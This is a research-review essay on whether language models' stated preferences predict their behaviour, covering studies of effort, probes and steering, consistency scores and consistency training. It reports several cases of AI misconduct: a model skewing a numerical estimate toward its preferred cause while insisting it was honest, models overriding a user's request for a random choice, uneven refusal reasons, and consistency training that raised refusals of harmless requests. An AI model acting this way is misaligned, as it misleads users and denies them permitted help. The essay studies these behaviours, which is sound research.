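We might expect a model to work harder for outcomes it prefers. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested this with 72 entities that a person might donate to. They asked five unnamed frontier models to choose between every pair, and separately to rank 36 of the entities at once. The rankings from the two methods agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

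In new conversations, the models then advised a user which of two entities to donate to. Their advice correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. They also refused more often when the choice involved entities they liked less. When three of the models refused over a favourite, they nearly always said that donating was a personal decision, but they gave that reason only 51% to 61% of the time when they refused over their least favourite entities.

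The agreement between a model's stated preferences and its advice shows that its ranking of charities carries over to a different task, but it doesn't show that the model cares whether its preferred charity gets the money. Asking which charity a model prefers and asking which one a user should support are nearly the same question, and the model could answer both by judging which charity does more good.

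In the next test, the models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the prompt said that correct answers would help the user win money for a particular entity. Two of the five models were more accurate for entities they preferred. One showed the opposite pattern, but it was significant in only one of the two sets of questions. The other two showed no relationship. Even in the model with the strongest effect, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred.

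Slama and colleagues also gave the models longer tasks that required tools, such as searching the web or breaking into a practice computer system. They found no effect of preference, but they compared only the five most and five least preferred entities, with five attempts per entity at each task. That gives 1,325 attempts per group on the 53 web and research tasks. With that many attempts, a true difference of two percentage points would usually go undetected, and one as small as the effect on the reading questions almost certainly would. They acknowledge that the test was too weak to detect small effects, and they found no evidence that preferences matter less on these tasks than on the reading questions.

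### Offering a preferred outcome for better writing

Most models answer reading questions about as well as they can, so there may be little room for extra effort. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* uses essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese, which leave more room. Each prompt described a competition and said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. Each outcome was a policy or a number of lives saved, taken from the top or bottom third of that model's own ranking.

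Three other models judged each pair of entries without seeing the outcomes. Across seven models and 8,400 pairs, the judges preferred the entry written for the better-liked outcome 51.2% of the time, excluding ties. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

To check that the judges could detect better work, the researchers made three other comparisons:

| First version | Second version | Judges preferred the first | 95% interval |
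|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Told to make a great effort | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The interval in the first row is consistent with a small effect, but not with one close to the effect of simply asking. Larger differences in the fitted scores didn't lead to larger differences in quality either. Offering to save 1,000 people produced no better writing than offering nothing.

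One objection is that the models may already have been writing as well as they could. The researchers therefore compared entries written for preferred outcomes with entries written under the ordinary prompt. The effort instruction had easily beaten that prompt, so the models could write better, but the entries for preferred outcomes won only 48.6% of the time. This rules out a limit on ability, though the models may still have learned in training to write to the same standard for everyone unless a user asks for more.

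Another objection is that the models didn't believe the scenario. A sponsor who will save 1,000 lives if an essay wins a prize is hard to take seriously, and a person who suspected a trick might not try harder either. But harmful outcomes in the same kind of competition did make the writing worse. This shows that the models responded to the stated outcome, but I don't think it shows they believed it. A model that has learned to avoid helping with bioweapons may hold back whenever a prompt mentions them, even if it treats the story as fiction.

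A reward that the model can receive within the conversation would avoid this difficulty. A researcher could promise the model a creative task next if its essay is good, and a list of temperatures to convert if it is poor. If the choices in *AI Revealed Preferences* reflect something the models want, this offer should be more likely to improve an essay than a distant sponsor would.

### A narrow preference or no desire

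These results may mean that the models have preferences that affect what they choose or advise but not how hard they work. Or the rankings may reflect only judgments about which outcomes are better, not desires, and a model can state such judgments without being moved to act on them.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* favours the second interpretation and concludes that choices between outcomes don't reveal desires of the kind that motivate people and animals. The action-based theory of desire gives this conclusion some support, but the theory covers only actions that the agent believes will help bring about what it desires. Picking option A obviously brings about option A, while it's uncertain whether a slightly better essay would change the result of a competition. A weak desire might therefore affect the choice but not the essay.

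Slama and colleagues suggest a similar pair of explanations for their own results. Training to be helpful may push models to do good work for any user, which would hide the effect of their preferences. Or the preferences may be shallow associations that produce consistent rankings but have little other effect. If training hides the preferences' effects, they could reappear in situations where being helpful doesn't clearly favor one choice.

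In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to settle a disagreement between friends by choosing one of two leisure activities completely at random. The models still tended to pick activities they had rated highly in separate conversations, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.82. When the models could use a coin-flipping tool, the correlations fell to around zero. So a preference can affect a model's choice even when the user has asked for a random one, although the experiment measured only choices, not effort.

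In another test, the user asked how many spots there are on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models' estimates shifted towards the good cause. In one case Claude Opus 4.6 kept lowering its estimate, from 54 million to 36 million, below the threshold of 40 million, while insisting that it was being honest. The outcome did affect the work in this test, where, unlike in an essay competition, it was clear which answer would lead to which result.

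Only one of Betley and colleagues' experiments measured effort directly. They told models to send bitcoin to various recipients with a tool that always failed, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. Models tried more often for recipients they had said they liked, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With about 15 recipients, a correlation must be around 0.5 to be significant, so the evidence is reasonable for Opus and weak for the other two. Betley and colleagues call the experiment exploratory. A model may also stop early out of caution rather than lack of effort, because it doubts that the user should be sending the money.

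Models' self-reports also match their choices better than their effort. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated how motivated they were to do various tasks, and in separate sessions chose between two tasks and had to carry out the one they chose. They tended to choose the task they had rated higher. When a model chose the same task twice, it had rated that task 12 points higher than the other on average. When it switched, the ratings didn't differ significantly, which suggests that it was nearly indifferent between the two. These results support the idea that models have preferences about which task to do, but leave open whether they do the preferred task any better.

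"No desire at all" seems too strong. The models do act on some of their rankings, sometimes against the user's instructions, and the null results for writing don't include the latest frontier models. But there is little evidence of extra effort, and a model's choice between two outcomes isn't enough to show that it will work harder to get the one it chose.

### Separating a changed desire from a changed belief

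Preferences also don't carry over from simple choices to games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models give more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in one-off choices than in strategic games. But the best move in a game depends on what the other player will do, so the difference may come from a model's beliefs about the other player rather than its desires.

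Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, measure the two separately. They describe a patient and ask the model for the probability p that the patient has a certain disease. In another conversation they give the same evidence and ask the model to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. If a false alarm costs F, a missed case costs M and deferring costs D, the expected costs are

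diagnose: F × (1 − p)

rule out: M × p

defer: D

They then find the costs that best fit all of the model's decisions, allowing for some randomness. Only the ratios between the costs matter, because doubling all three and the randomness leaves the predictions unchanged.

Suppose the loss is 1 for a false diagnosis (F), 4 for a missed disease (M) and 0.5 for deferring (D). If the model estimates a 30% chance of disease, the expected loss is 0.7 for diagnosing it, 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model defers. If its estimate rises to 60%, the expected loss from diagnosing falls to 0.4, and it makes the diagnosis. It would also make the diagnosis if its estimate stayed at 30% but the loss from deferring rose to 0.8. The change in belief and the change in preference lead to the same decision.

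They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical problems. The fitted costs accounted for 61% to 82% of each model's decisions, while the costs the models said they would use accounted for only 24% to 60%. Asking a model what it wants is therefore a poor substitute for observing its decisions. However, a high percentage doesn't always reveal much about how a model weighs a missed case against a false alarm. Some models deferred almost every time, and a very low cost of deferring is enough to explain those decisions.

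The models became more decisive when the prompt for the decision included their own estimate from the separate conversation. This was the study's most surprising result, because the estimate should have given them no new information. They acted as if deferring had become more costly, and the fitted costs now accounted for 85% to 100% of their decisions.

The researchers conclude that stating a probability changes a model's effective preferences as well as its information. To test this further, they gave models the correct probabilities and tried to predict how much their decisions would improve. Predictions that held the fitted costs fixed failed, with a correlation of −0.26 between predicted and actual improvement. Predictions that let the costs change did much better, at 0.75, though they had an advantage because the new costs were estimated from the same decisions whose improvement was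 being predicted.

Another explanation is that the probability a model reports isn't the one it acts on. When the prompt contains no number, the model may decide from a vaguer impression of the patient, and when the prompt does contain one, the model may use it instead. The number would then change the belief the model acts on, but not its preferences. Yamin and colleagues show that random errors in the reported probabilities hardly affect the fitted costs, and they chose the question they used to elicit the probabilities partly because its answers had fitted the models' decisions well in earlier tests. This makes the explanation less likely, but it doesn't rule out a consistent difference between what a model reports and what it acts on.

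The method could help explain why models prefer shorter tedious lists. A researcher could ask each model, in a separate conversation, how likely it is to make a mistake in 80 conversions and in 160, and then check whether these estimates predict its choices. If they account for the whole gap between tedious and creative tasks, the model is equally averse to mistakes in both but expects more of them in tedious tasks. If a gap remains between tasks in which it expects equally few mistakes, the preference depends on something else about the task.

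## Evidence from inside the model

The experiments so far all infer a model's preferences from its output, where a change in preferences can look the same as a change in how the model answers. The two might look different inside the model. An internal measure of the value the model assigns to an option should change if a context changes that value, but it need not change if a new phrasing disturbs only the last step, where the model turns its evaluation into a letter.

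When a model chooses between investments labeled "A" and "B", its final scores for the letters already mix its view of the investments with its tendency to favor certain letters. Researchers have to look at earlier steps to separate the two. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, moving an investment to another place on the menu could change its score, and adding a third investment that was strictly worse could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. The order of preference mostly stayed the same while its strength changed.

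### Activations, probes and steering

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Gemma-3-27B, a Google model that anyone can download and inspect, has 62 layers, each with 5,376 activations per token.

A linear probe is a formula that reads one quantity from the activations:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The h's are the activations, the w's are fixed weights and b is a constant. Researchers choose the weights so that the score matches something they have measured, such as how strongly a model prefers a task, and then test the formula on tasks they didn't use to choose the weights.

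The weights also define a direction in which all the activations can be shifted at once. Steering means adding some amount of that direction to the activations while the model is running. If the score only correlates with a preference, steering should have little effect on what the model chooses.

### A probe for preferred tasks

Gilg and colleagues took 6,000 tasks from five collections, including real ChatGPT requests, competition maths problems and harmful requests. They fitted utilities to the choices that Gemma-3-27B and the larger Qwen-3.5-122B made between pairs of tasks, then trained probes on each model to predict those utilities. The probes read one task at a time, when the model has no choice to make, so they can't work by detecting which option the model is about to name.

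On new tasks, the probe's scores correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left a topic out of the training and tested the probe on it, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. A probe that had only learned that the model likes maths and avoids harmful requests should do worse than this on an unseen topic. But the probe could still rely on features that many topics share, such as how open-ended a task is. A better test is to keep the task the same and change the context.

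The researchers put a sentence such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" before tasks about cheese, and did the same for seven other subjects. On the matching tasks, the change in the probe's score correlated at about 0.95 with the change in how often the model chose the task. This slightly overstates the probe's accuracy, because half the prompts were positive about the subject and half were negative, so a probe that got only the direction of the change right would also show a strong correlation.

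Two other tests were stricter. An earlier write-up of the project, *models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, refitted Gemma's utilities under these prompts. The new utilities had a correlation of only 0.11 with the old ones, yet the original probe predicted them with a correlation of 0.63. The other test used two versions of a ten-sentence biography that differed in one sentence, which described the person as either fascinated by a subject, such as TED talks on AI, or painfully bored by it. The probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. Both versions mentioned the subject, so the mention alone can't explain the result.

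### Harmful tasks under an evil persona

Gilg and colleagues also told the models to be Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty. They used about 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless rewrite. Gemma's scores were lower for the harmful requests than for the harmless ones without the persona (a gap of −4.52) and higher with it (+1.15).

For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on a text encoder, a separate model that turns a passage into numbers and makes no choices. The encoder's gap shrank by about two-thirds, from −3.23 to −1.01, but never reversed. The lack of a reversal suggests that the flip in Gemma involves more than a description of the text. The shrinkage means that some of the change can occur in any system that reads the persona along with the request.

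The clean reversal also appeared in only one of four set-ups, when the researchers read Gemma's score at the end of a reply they had written for it. In Gemma at the end of the user's message, and in Qwen at both places, the gap narrowed without reversing. The biography test worked on both models, so it is better evidence that the score follows the context, even if the evil persona is more striking.

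### What steering adds

To steer Gemma, the researchers added the direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. Varying the strength and sign changed the probability of choosing a given task from 0.01 to 0.99 across 150 pairs. The maximum strength was only 6% of the typical size of the activations. Steering only one task shifted choices by about 50 percentage points. The researchers chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, so the exact range is exploratory, but an effect this large is unlikely to depend on that decision.

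The philosopher Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, calls this the strongest evidence to date of something close to an internal scale of value that drives a model's choices. He also points to two results that limit this evidence. When Gilg and colleagues removed the direction from Gemma's activations, about 98% to 99% of its choices stayed the same, so the direction is at most part of how the model chooses. On Qwen, the probe predicted preferences even better, but steering at a similar strength moved choices by at most about 6 points in a pilot with ten pairs of tasks. Much stronger steering never moved them by more than 17 points.

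Steering shows that the direction can change Gemma's choices, but "You adore cheese" might change them in some other way. A researcher could check by giving Gemma that instruction while holding the probe's score at the value it has without the instruction. If Gemma chose cheese tasks less often than with the instruction alone, the instruction must work at least partly through this direction. If Gemma chose them just as often, the direction may be only one of several places where the model records the same preference.

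The probe may also stop working when the context changes too much. When Gilg and colleagues trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights instead of describing it in a prompt, the original probe's scores correlated at −0.10 with the new model's preferences. It did better with milder characters that another team trained into a small Llama model. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* likewise reports that models encode the same trait differently under different personas. An unchanged probe score in a new context is therefore weak evidence that the preference hasn't changed.

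All of these contexts tell the model what to like or who to be. Gilg and colleagues didn't test settings like the Reddit posts and school essays in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, where nobody told the models which country to favour.

### Liking a task or being expected to choose it

"You adore cheese" is in effect an instruction to behave like someone who adores cheese, so the probe might measure how well a task fits that instruction instead of how much the model wants to do it.

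Gilg and colleagues' best reply comes from steering the evil persona. If the direction represented obedience to the persona, adding it to either task should push the model towards the harmful one. Instead, the model chose whichever task the researchers had steered, even when that task was helpful. They also trained the probe without any persona prompt. When a prompt expressed conflicting tastes, such as loving maths but finding cheese tedious, the probe still tracked how the model's choices changed (a correlation of 0.88), although the prompt didn't say which taste should take priority. They accept that these results don't rule out every explanation based on following instructions.

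One remaining explanation is that the direction marks a particular task as the one the situation calls for. Adding it to a helpful task would then make even the evil persona choose that task, which is what happened. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, raise a similar worry about the same Gemma model. They found directions that separated true answers from false ones and ethical answers from unethical ones. Both reversed after a short exchange announcing that it was "opposite day". They suggest that such directions may track the behaviour the model treats as correct, which is usually also the truthful or ethical behaviour.

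A probe can't separate two things that always coincide in the examples used to fit it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a game in which a model should tell an ally the truth and lie to a rival. With an ally, the true answer and the required answer are identical. Jayabahu fitted a probe for truth on those cases and tried it on a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to lie to every rival. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the probe scored 0.006, almost perfectly backwards. A probe fitted on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still encoded the truth. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, which may have helped.

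Gilg and colleagues' probe has a similar problem. The default assistant generally likes the tasks an assistant should do, and the evil persona likes the tasks an evil character should do, so the probe could be measuring either what the model likes or what the situation calls for. A prompt could separate the two by saying, for example, "You hate cheese, but your job today is to choose the task about cheese." If the model chose that task while the probe's score for it stayed low, the probe would be measuring something closer to liking. If the score rose with the choice, the probe would be measuring what the situation calls for.

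Adding prompts like this to the training examples should give a better probe, but it may not be enough. Lampinen and colleagues included opposite-day prompts when they fitted a new direction for truth. The new direction still reversed during role-play for questions about the topic of the conversation, but stayed roughly the same for unrelated facts.

This dispute matters a great deal for whether the model has a desire but less for whether its choices are noise, because a score that tracks which response suits the situation still depends on the context.

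### Changing only the wording

Gilg and colleagues don't compare the probe's scores across prompts that differ only in wording. In one of their closest checks, adding "You are a helpful assistant." left Gemma's utilities almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.975), but those utilities came from the model's choices, not the probe.

In another check, researchers copied activations from the end of one prompt into a second prompt with the same two tasks in the opposite order. This reversed the model's choice about 84% of the time. The rate fell to 75% when the second prompt called the tasks 1 and 2 instead of A and B, and to 31% when it contained two unrelated tasks. So the activations contained information about both the preferred task and its position, and the information about the task mostly survived relabelling. But this check concerns a choice the model has already made, while the probe's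 score is supposed to show how much the model values each task before choosing.

The missing experiment would test every combination of context and wording. A researcher could express a love of cheese in several ways, such as "You adore cheese" and "Cheese is your favourite thing in the world", do the same for a hatred of cheese, and phrase each task in several ways. She would then record the model's choices and the probe's scores.

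The rewording has to change the text that the probe scores. The probe scores each task alone, so relabelling the options or rephrasing the question about which to choose can't change the score, and a stable score would prove nothing. To study those changes, she would have to score the tasks within the prompt that offers the choice.

She should also use the same probe throughout. When Jayabahu refitted a truth probe for each of 14 versions of a system prompt, the results ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which made it look as if some versions had reversed the model's internal record of the truth. A single fixed probe gave 0.875 to 1.000 on the same versions.

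Any rewording will move the score slightly, so the change in score matters only relative to the change in choices. Suppose "You adore cheese" raises the rate at which a model chooses a cheese task from 50% to 90%, and raises the task's score by 2 points. If a rewording has the same effect on choices because it changes how the model values the task, the score should again rise by about 2 points, but if it affects only the final answer, the score should hardly move.

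| Score when the context changes choices | Score when rewording changes choices | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | Stays | The context changes how the model values the task, and the wording affects only its answer |
| Moves | Moves | The wording also changes how the model values the task, or the probe is reacting to the phrasing |
| Stays | Stays | Both act after the point where the probe reads, or the probe is missing the preference |
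| Stays | Moves | The probe is reacting to the phrasing |

Research on truth suggests that the second row is a real possibility. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to statements, rearranged their words and translated them. As the text became less familiar to a model, its activations separated true statements from false ones less well. The researchers trained new probes for each version, so the decline wasn't just an old probe failing on new text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model's true-or-false answers deteriorated faster than the separation in its activations (standardised slopes of −0.64 and −0.43), so wording can disturb both.

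A probe can also fail when questions are reworded. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a direction for honesty scored almost perfectly on the original questions but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases, where 0.5 is chance.

Other results are more encouraging. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) attributes only 5.4% of the variance in an internal measure of correctness to paraphrasing, though its paraphrases merely added openings such as "Simply put". *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) finds that when a prompt asks about a different attribute of the same material, activations in most layers change in largely the same way across three paraphrases.

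If the preference score moved with the wording, the researcher could check whether the fixed probe still predicted the model's choices among the other tasks in the reworded prompts. If its accuracy collapsed, the probe would be at fault. If it predicted as well as before, the wording had probably changed how the model valued the task. She would then need to check whether the new wording had added relevant information. If it hadn't, the preference itself would be unstable, as well as the answers.

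## How consistency scores are misread

Most consistency evaluations examine only a model's behavior. A low score can mean that the model has no settled preferences or that its preferences have exceptions. Readers assume the first, and researchers who look for exceptions too readily can mistake noise for them.

### A general principle and its exceptions

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han asked three models 23 general questions, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. They worded each question 11 ways and took each model's more common answer as its stated principle. They then gave each model 124 detailed situations and recorded which principle each choice fitted.

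Gu and colleagues' main score, deviation, is the gap between how often a model endorses a principle and how often it follows it. In the paper's worked example, a model endorses a principle in 9 of 11 wordings (82%) but follows it in only 5 of 10 situations (50%), so its deviation is 0.32. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because about 84% of its answers to the general questions were neutral.

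A model can deviate without contradicting itself. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable. It chose to have a self-driving car swerve into one person to avoid hitting five pedestrians, but chose not to swerve when that would hit two people. The researchers count this as a shift from utilitarianism, roughly the view that we should do whatever has the best outcome, to a duty not to harm. But GPT-4.1 had only agreed to trade one life for five, and someone can accept that trade and still refuse to trade two for five.

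GPT-4.1's explanation doesn't fit this reading, though. Its stated reason was that the car shouldn't deliberately target new victims, which is just as good a reason not to hit one person. To test whether the model has a threshold, the researchers could vary the number of people the car would hit by swerving, from one to four, and word each version several ways. A model with a threshold should switch its answer once, at about the same number in each wording. They could also ask in a separate conversation whether it is acceptable to sacrifice two people to save five. If the model answered yes and still refused to swerve, the refusal would be much harder to explain as an unstated condition.

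In other cases the general question and the detailed one are about different things. GPT-4.1 agreed that pay should reflect how much employees contribute. In the detailed version, someone contributes 5% less than others but insists on equal bonuses, and the model has to explain why. GPT-4.1 answered that the person wanted more money when the person was a colleague, but that performance is hard to measure when the person was "you". These answers show a double standard about motives, which is compatible with any view about pay.

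The nearest thing to a clear contradiction would come from a question about gender stereotypes. Suppose a model agrees that language models should avoid stereotypes about occupations, then completes a sentence about a nurse with "she" and one about an engineer with "he". The principle covers exactly this case, and nothing about nursing or engineering justifies an exception. (One of these answers alone would prove little, because the model has to pick "she" or "he".)

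A preference can also depend on something we don't want it to depend on. When GPT-4.1 played Peter, it chose the more attractive of two women. When it played Kate, who had the same looks and income as Peter, it chose the higher-earning of two men. Gu and colleagues attribute this to a gender stereotype, although GPT-4.1 cited compatibility to explain its choice for Kate and never mentioned gender. If the pattern persists when the prompt is reworded, the preference is conditional, but a company might still want to remove it.

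Some of the 124 situations also differ only in wording. One pair describes the same treatment for 300 patients either as saving 100 or as leaving 200 to die. If a model changes its answer between the two, that is a framing effect, as in the disease problem, but it counts toward the same average as the choice about the car. A model with sensible exceptions and a model swayed by phrasing can therefore get the same score. The score also depends on which situations the researchers include. If the two assistants with equal averages both said that answers should always be brief, each would deviate by 0.5, but the first would deviate by only 0.18 if nine in ten situations were code reviews.

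Gu and colleagues also report the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of the distance between the stated and actual percentages. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.697 and Gemini 0.424, and they conclude that context changes GPT-4.1's internal reasoning more deeply. But they calculated both measures from the same answers, and the divergence is much larger when a model's stated answers are nearly unanimous. By their formula, a fall from 100% to 50% scores 1.20, while a fall from 75% to 25% scores 0.24. GPT-4.1's higher average may only mean that it stated its principles more firmly.

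*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) suggests that sensitivity to context may be useful in some settings and harmful in others, such as legal judgment. It points out that people's moral judgments also vary with the emotional impact of a case and how close they are to those involved. A deviation of zero is therefore not an obvious target.

### When the answer is "it depends"

A model can state conditions on its preference only if the researcher allows that answer. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared what 24 models said and did about 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. The researchers asked the models which of two values should take priority in general. The models also chose actions in 3,000 dilemmas, such as one facing an AI system that monitors a clinical trial, where each action supported certain values. The researchers ranked the values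 separately from each set of answers and correlated the two rankings.

They did this under three protocols. In two of them, the models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" as well as choosing a side.

| General questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| May stay neutral | Must choose | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
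| May stay neutral | May stay neutral | Near zero or negative for many models |

On the general questions, 48% to 100% of answers were neutral, depending on the model. Mahajan and colleagues left all neutral answers out of the rankings because keeping them would have produced too many ties.

Excluding some general comparisons therefore raised Llama's correlation from 0.2 to 0.7, even though its choices in the dilemmas stayed the same. The researchers describe the excluded comparisons as weak or indeterminate, which is reasonable if the model is indifferent. But a model may also answer "Depends" because it has strong preferences that reverse with the circumstances. The 0.7 suggests that Llama mostly acts on the priorities it states without qualification, but it doesn't measure whether Llama acts on its qualified ones.

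The near-zero correlations are also hard to interpret. The researchers excluded models only if more than 99% of their answers were neutral, so a model could remain in the comparison with about 30 decisive answers to 3,000 dilemmas, which is very little evidence for ranking 16 values. Mahajan and colleagues agree that the correlation becomes unreliable with so few decisive answers, and they recommend modelling neutral answers instead of discarding them.

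Researchers need to treat "Depends" and "Equal Preference" separately because the two answers predict different behaviour. If a model is indifferent between privacy and truthfulness, a small extra benefit on either side should decide its choice. If its priority depends on the case, it might choose privacy nearly every time for medical records and truthfulness nearly every time for financial audits, and a small benefit should rarely change either choice. A researcher can ask the model what its answer depends on and then vary that feature in new dilemmas.

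The model might also be unable to compare the options. This differs from being indifferent between them, because a small benefit added to one option needn't settle the choice. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that forcing a choice between such options can make a fully rational agent look less than rational. In *Mind the Gap*, the fourth answer choice combined "It depends" with "cannot decide", so a model with clear conditions and a model with no idea would give the same answer.

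Offering a neutral option can also create artefacts. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave models partial information about someone's preferences and asked whether that person preferred one item to another. When the models could answer that there was not enough information, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised more of the unanswerable questions, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet started choosing that option even when the answer followed from the information given. An evaluation that allows "Depends" therefore needs some questions with obvious answers, to show how often a model gives that reply by default.

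### Finding conditions in noise

A researcher who compares enough contexts will find a few that look one-sided by luck alone. Because preferences can have exceptions, she may be tempted to explain every odd result as one. If a model seems to prefer short tax letters and long recipes, for example, she can easily think of a reason for both.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured how much putting thousands of made-up words in front of exam questions changed a model's accuracy on each one. But accuracy on a question varies between samples anyway, and the questions that seem worst affected will include some with unlucky samples. They therefore used the answers given without the extra words to estimate how much change sampling alone would produce, and subtracted it. As a further check, they picked out the worst-affected questions with one set of answers and measured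 the effect with another.

These precautions can change the result considerably. When the researchers used the same answers to measure both a model's uncertainty about a question and the size of its change, the correlation between them was 0.66. When they used separate answers for each, it fell to 0.21.

Even a pattern that predicts new choices may not be a preference. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* describes mixtures of rankings that often predicted new choices. But when the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 14B to compare city populations, two of the rankings they inferred placed Denver third in the United States, while the main one placed it 41st. Denver is actually 19th. These rankings reflect structured confusion about Denver's population, not an occasional desire for the city to be bigger.

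### High scores that hide large shifts

A high score can also mislead. If a model keeps the same preference in 19 contexts and reverses it in a twentieth, its preference is consistent 95% of the time, but a hospital would want to know if the exception was medical advice. Similarly, the correlation of 0.96 in the study of writing contexts does not rule out shifts in exchange rates. The deviation score in *Alignment Revisited* can be zero for a model that depends entirely on context. Suppose a model endorses a principle in half the wordings, follows it in every business case and ignores it in every medical one. If there are equal numbers of business and medical cases, it both endorses and follows the principle 50% of the time, so the score is zero.

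Zhang and colleagues measured shifts that cancel in this way. The made-up words left GPT-4.1's average accuracy unchanged at 78.0% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. But on the tenth of questions where the words did most harm, accuracy fell by an average of 19.7 percentage points after the correction for sampling, and gains on other questions offset the loss. The worst-affected questions differed between models, so testing one model doesn't show where another will fail. These shifts were noise because the words were meaningless, but an average can hide conditional shifts just as easily.

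### Do models have only context?

Some people conclude from this variation that models have no preferences. Microsoft's *Models don't have preferences, they have context* (2026), a post by the developer advocate Waldek Mastykarz, argues this using the example of web frameworks, which are toolkits for building websites. If someone asks a model in an empty chat which framework to use, it will probably recommend React, which dominates its training data. If they ask in a project that already contains files for Svelte, a rival framework, it will recommend that instead. Mastykarz concludes that the preference for React was never real, and advises developers to test models in realistic projects.

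The advice is good, but the example doesn't support the conclusion. Someone who knows that a model recommends Svelte in Svelte projects and React in an empty chat can predict what it will recommend next time. Salt is soluble even though it dissolves only when someone puts it in water, and a disposition to choose can be conditional in the same way. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* calls a model's preferences a "context-indexed family of stances". The answer in an empty chat is part of that family too, and it matters because many people ask questions there.

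Mastykarz also says that the model is only completing a pattern. That may explain what produces the disposition, but it doesn't show that the model lacks one. It is a better objection to the claim that the model wants to suit the project. A developer could test that claim inside a Svelte project by telling the model that another team, which knows only React, will build a separate website, and asking which framework to use for it. A model that aims to suit the people doing the work should recommend React, while one that repeats whatever it finds in the prompt should recommend Svelte.

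Shifts caused by irrelevant material are better evidence for Mastykarz's view. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that adding text or images with no bearing on a moral question could shift models' judgments by over 30%. The paper presents this as support for a "situationist" account, on which a model's behaviour depends more on its situation than on stable values. A sensible condition on the model's preferences can't explain these shifts. If most of a model's variation were like this, there would be little point in saying it had preferences, so the dispute depends on how much of the variation follows relevant features.

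### Training models to be consistent

Misreading a score does more damage if developers then train a model to improve the score. The main work on this kind of training from 2025, *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues), starts with pairs of prompts. The clean prompt makes a request, and the wrapped prompt adds something that shouldn't affect the response, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer or a role-play meant to get round a refusal.

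One method, bias-augmented consistency training, trains the model to give the same response to the wrapped prompt as it gave to the clean one. Another, activation consistency training, trains the model to keep its activations on the wrapped prompt close to those on the clean one. Both train the model to ignore a difference that people have judged irrelevant. The first method cut the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused many more harmless requests that looked harmful. Irpan and colleagues warn that models might learn to ignore too much.

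*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tested this directly on two small models with four training methods. Some of the hints, such as "I believe the answer is B", were correct and others were wrong. On questions that the models got wrong without a hint, training reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones, with a difference of at most 7 percentage points. Training was also much less effective when the hint came after the answer options instead of before the question, where it had been during training. An evaluation that used only wrong hints in the original position would have missed both problems.

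This test is demanding because a bare hint contains no evidence, and a model that doesn't know the answer can't tell a good hint from a bad one. The danger is greater for preferences, since what a user says they want should often change the response. One training example in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) is a question about what to do with a small emergency fund. The wrapped version adds that the user is willing to take significant risks for higher returns, and the training teaches the model to respond as if the user hadn't said so. The researchers did this because they were treating models that had been deliberately trained to give reckless financial advice. There is also a case for caution with anyone's emergency fund. But a model that generalised from this example might ignore the risk preferences of every investor.

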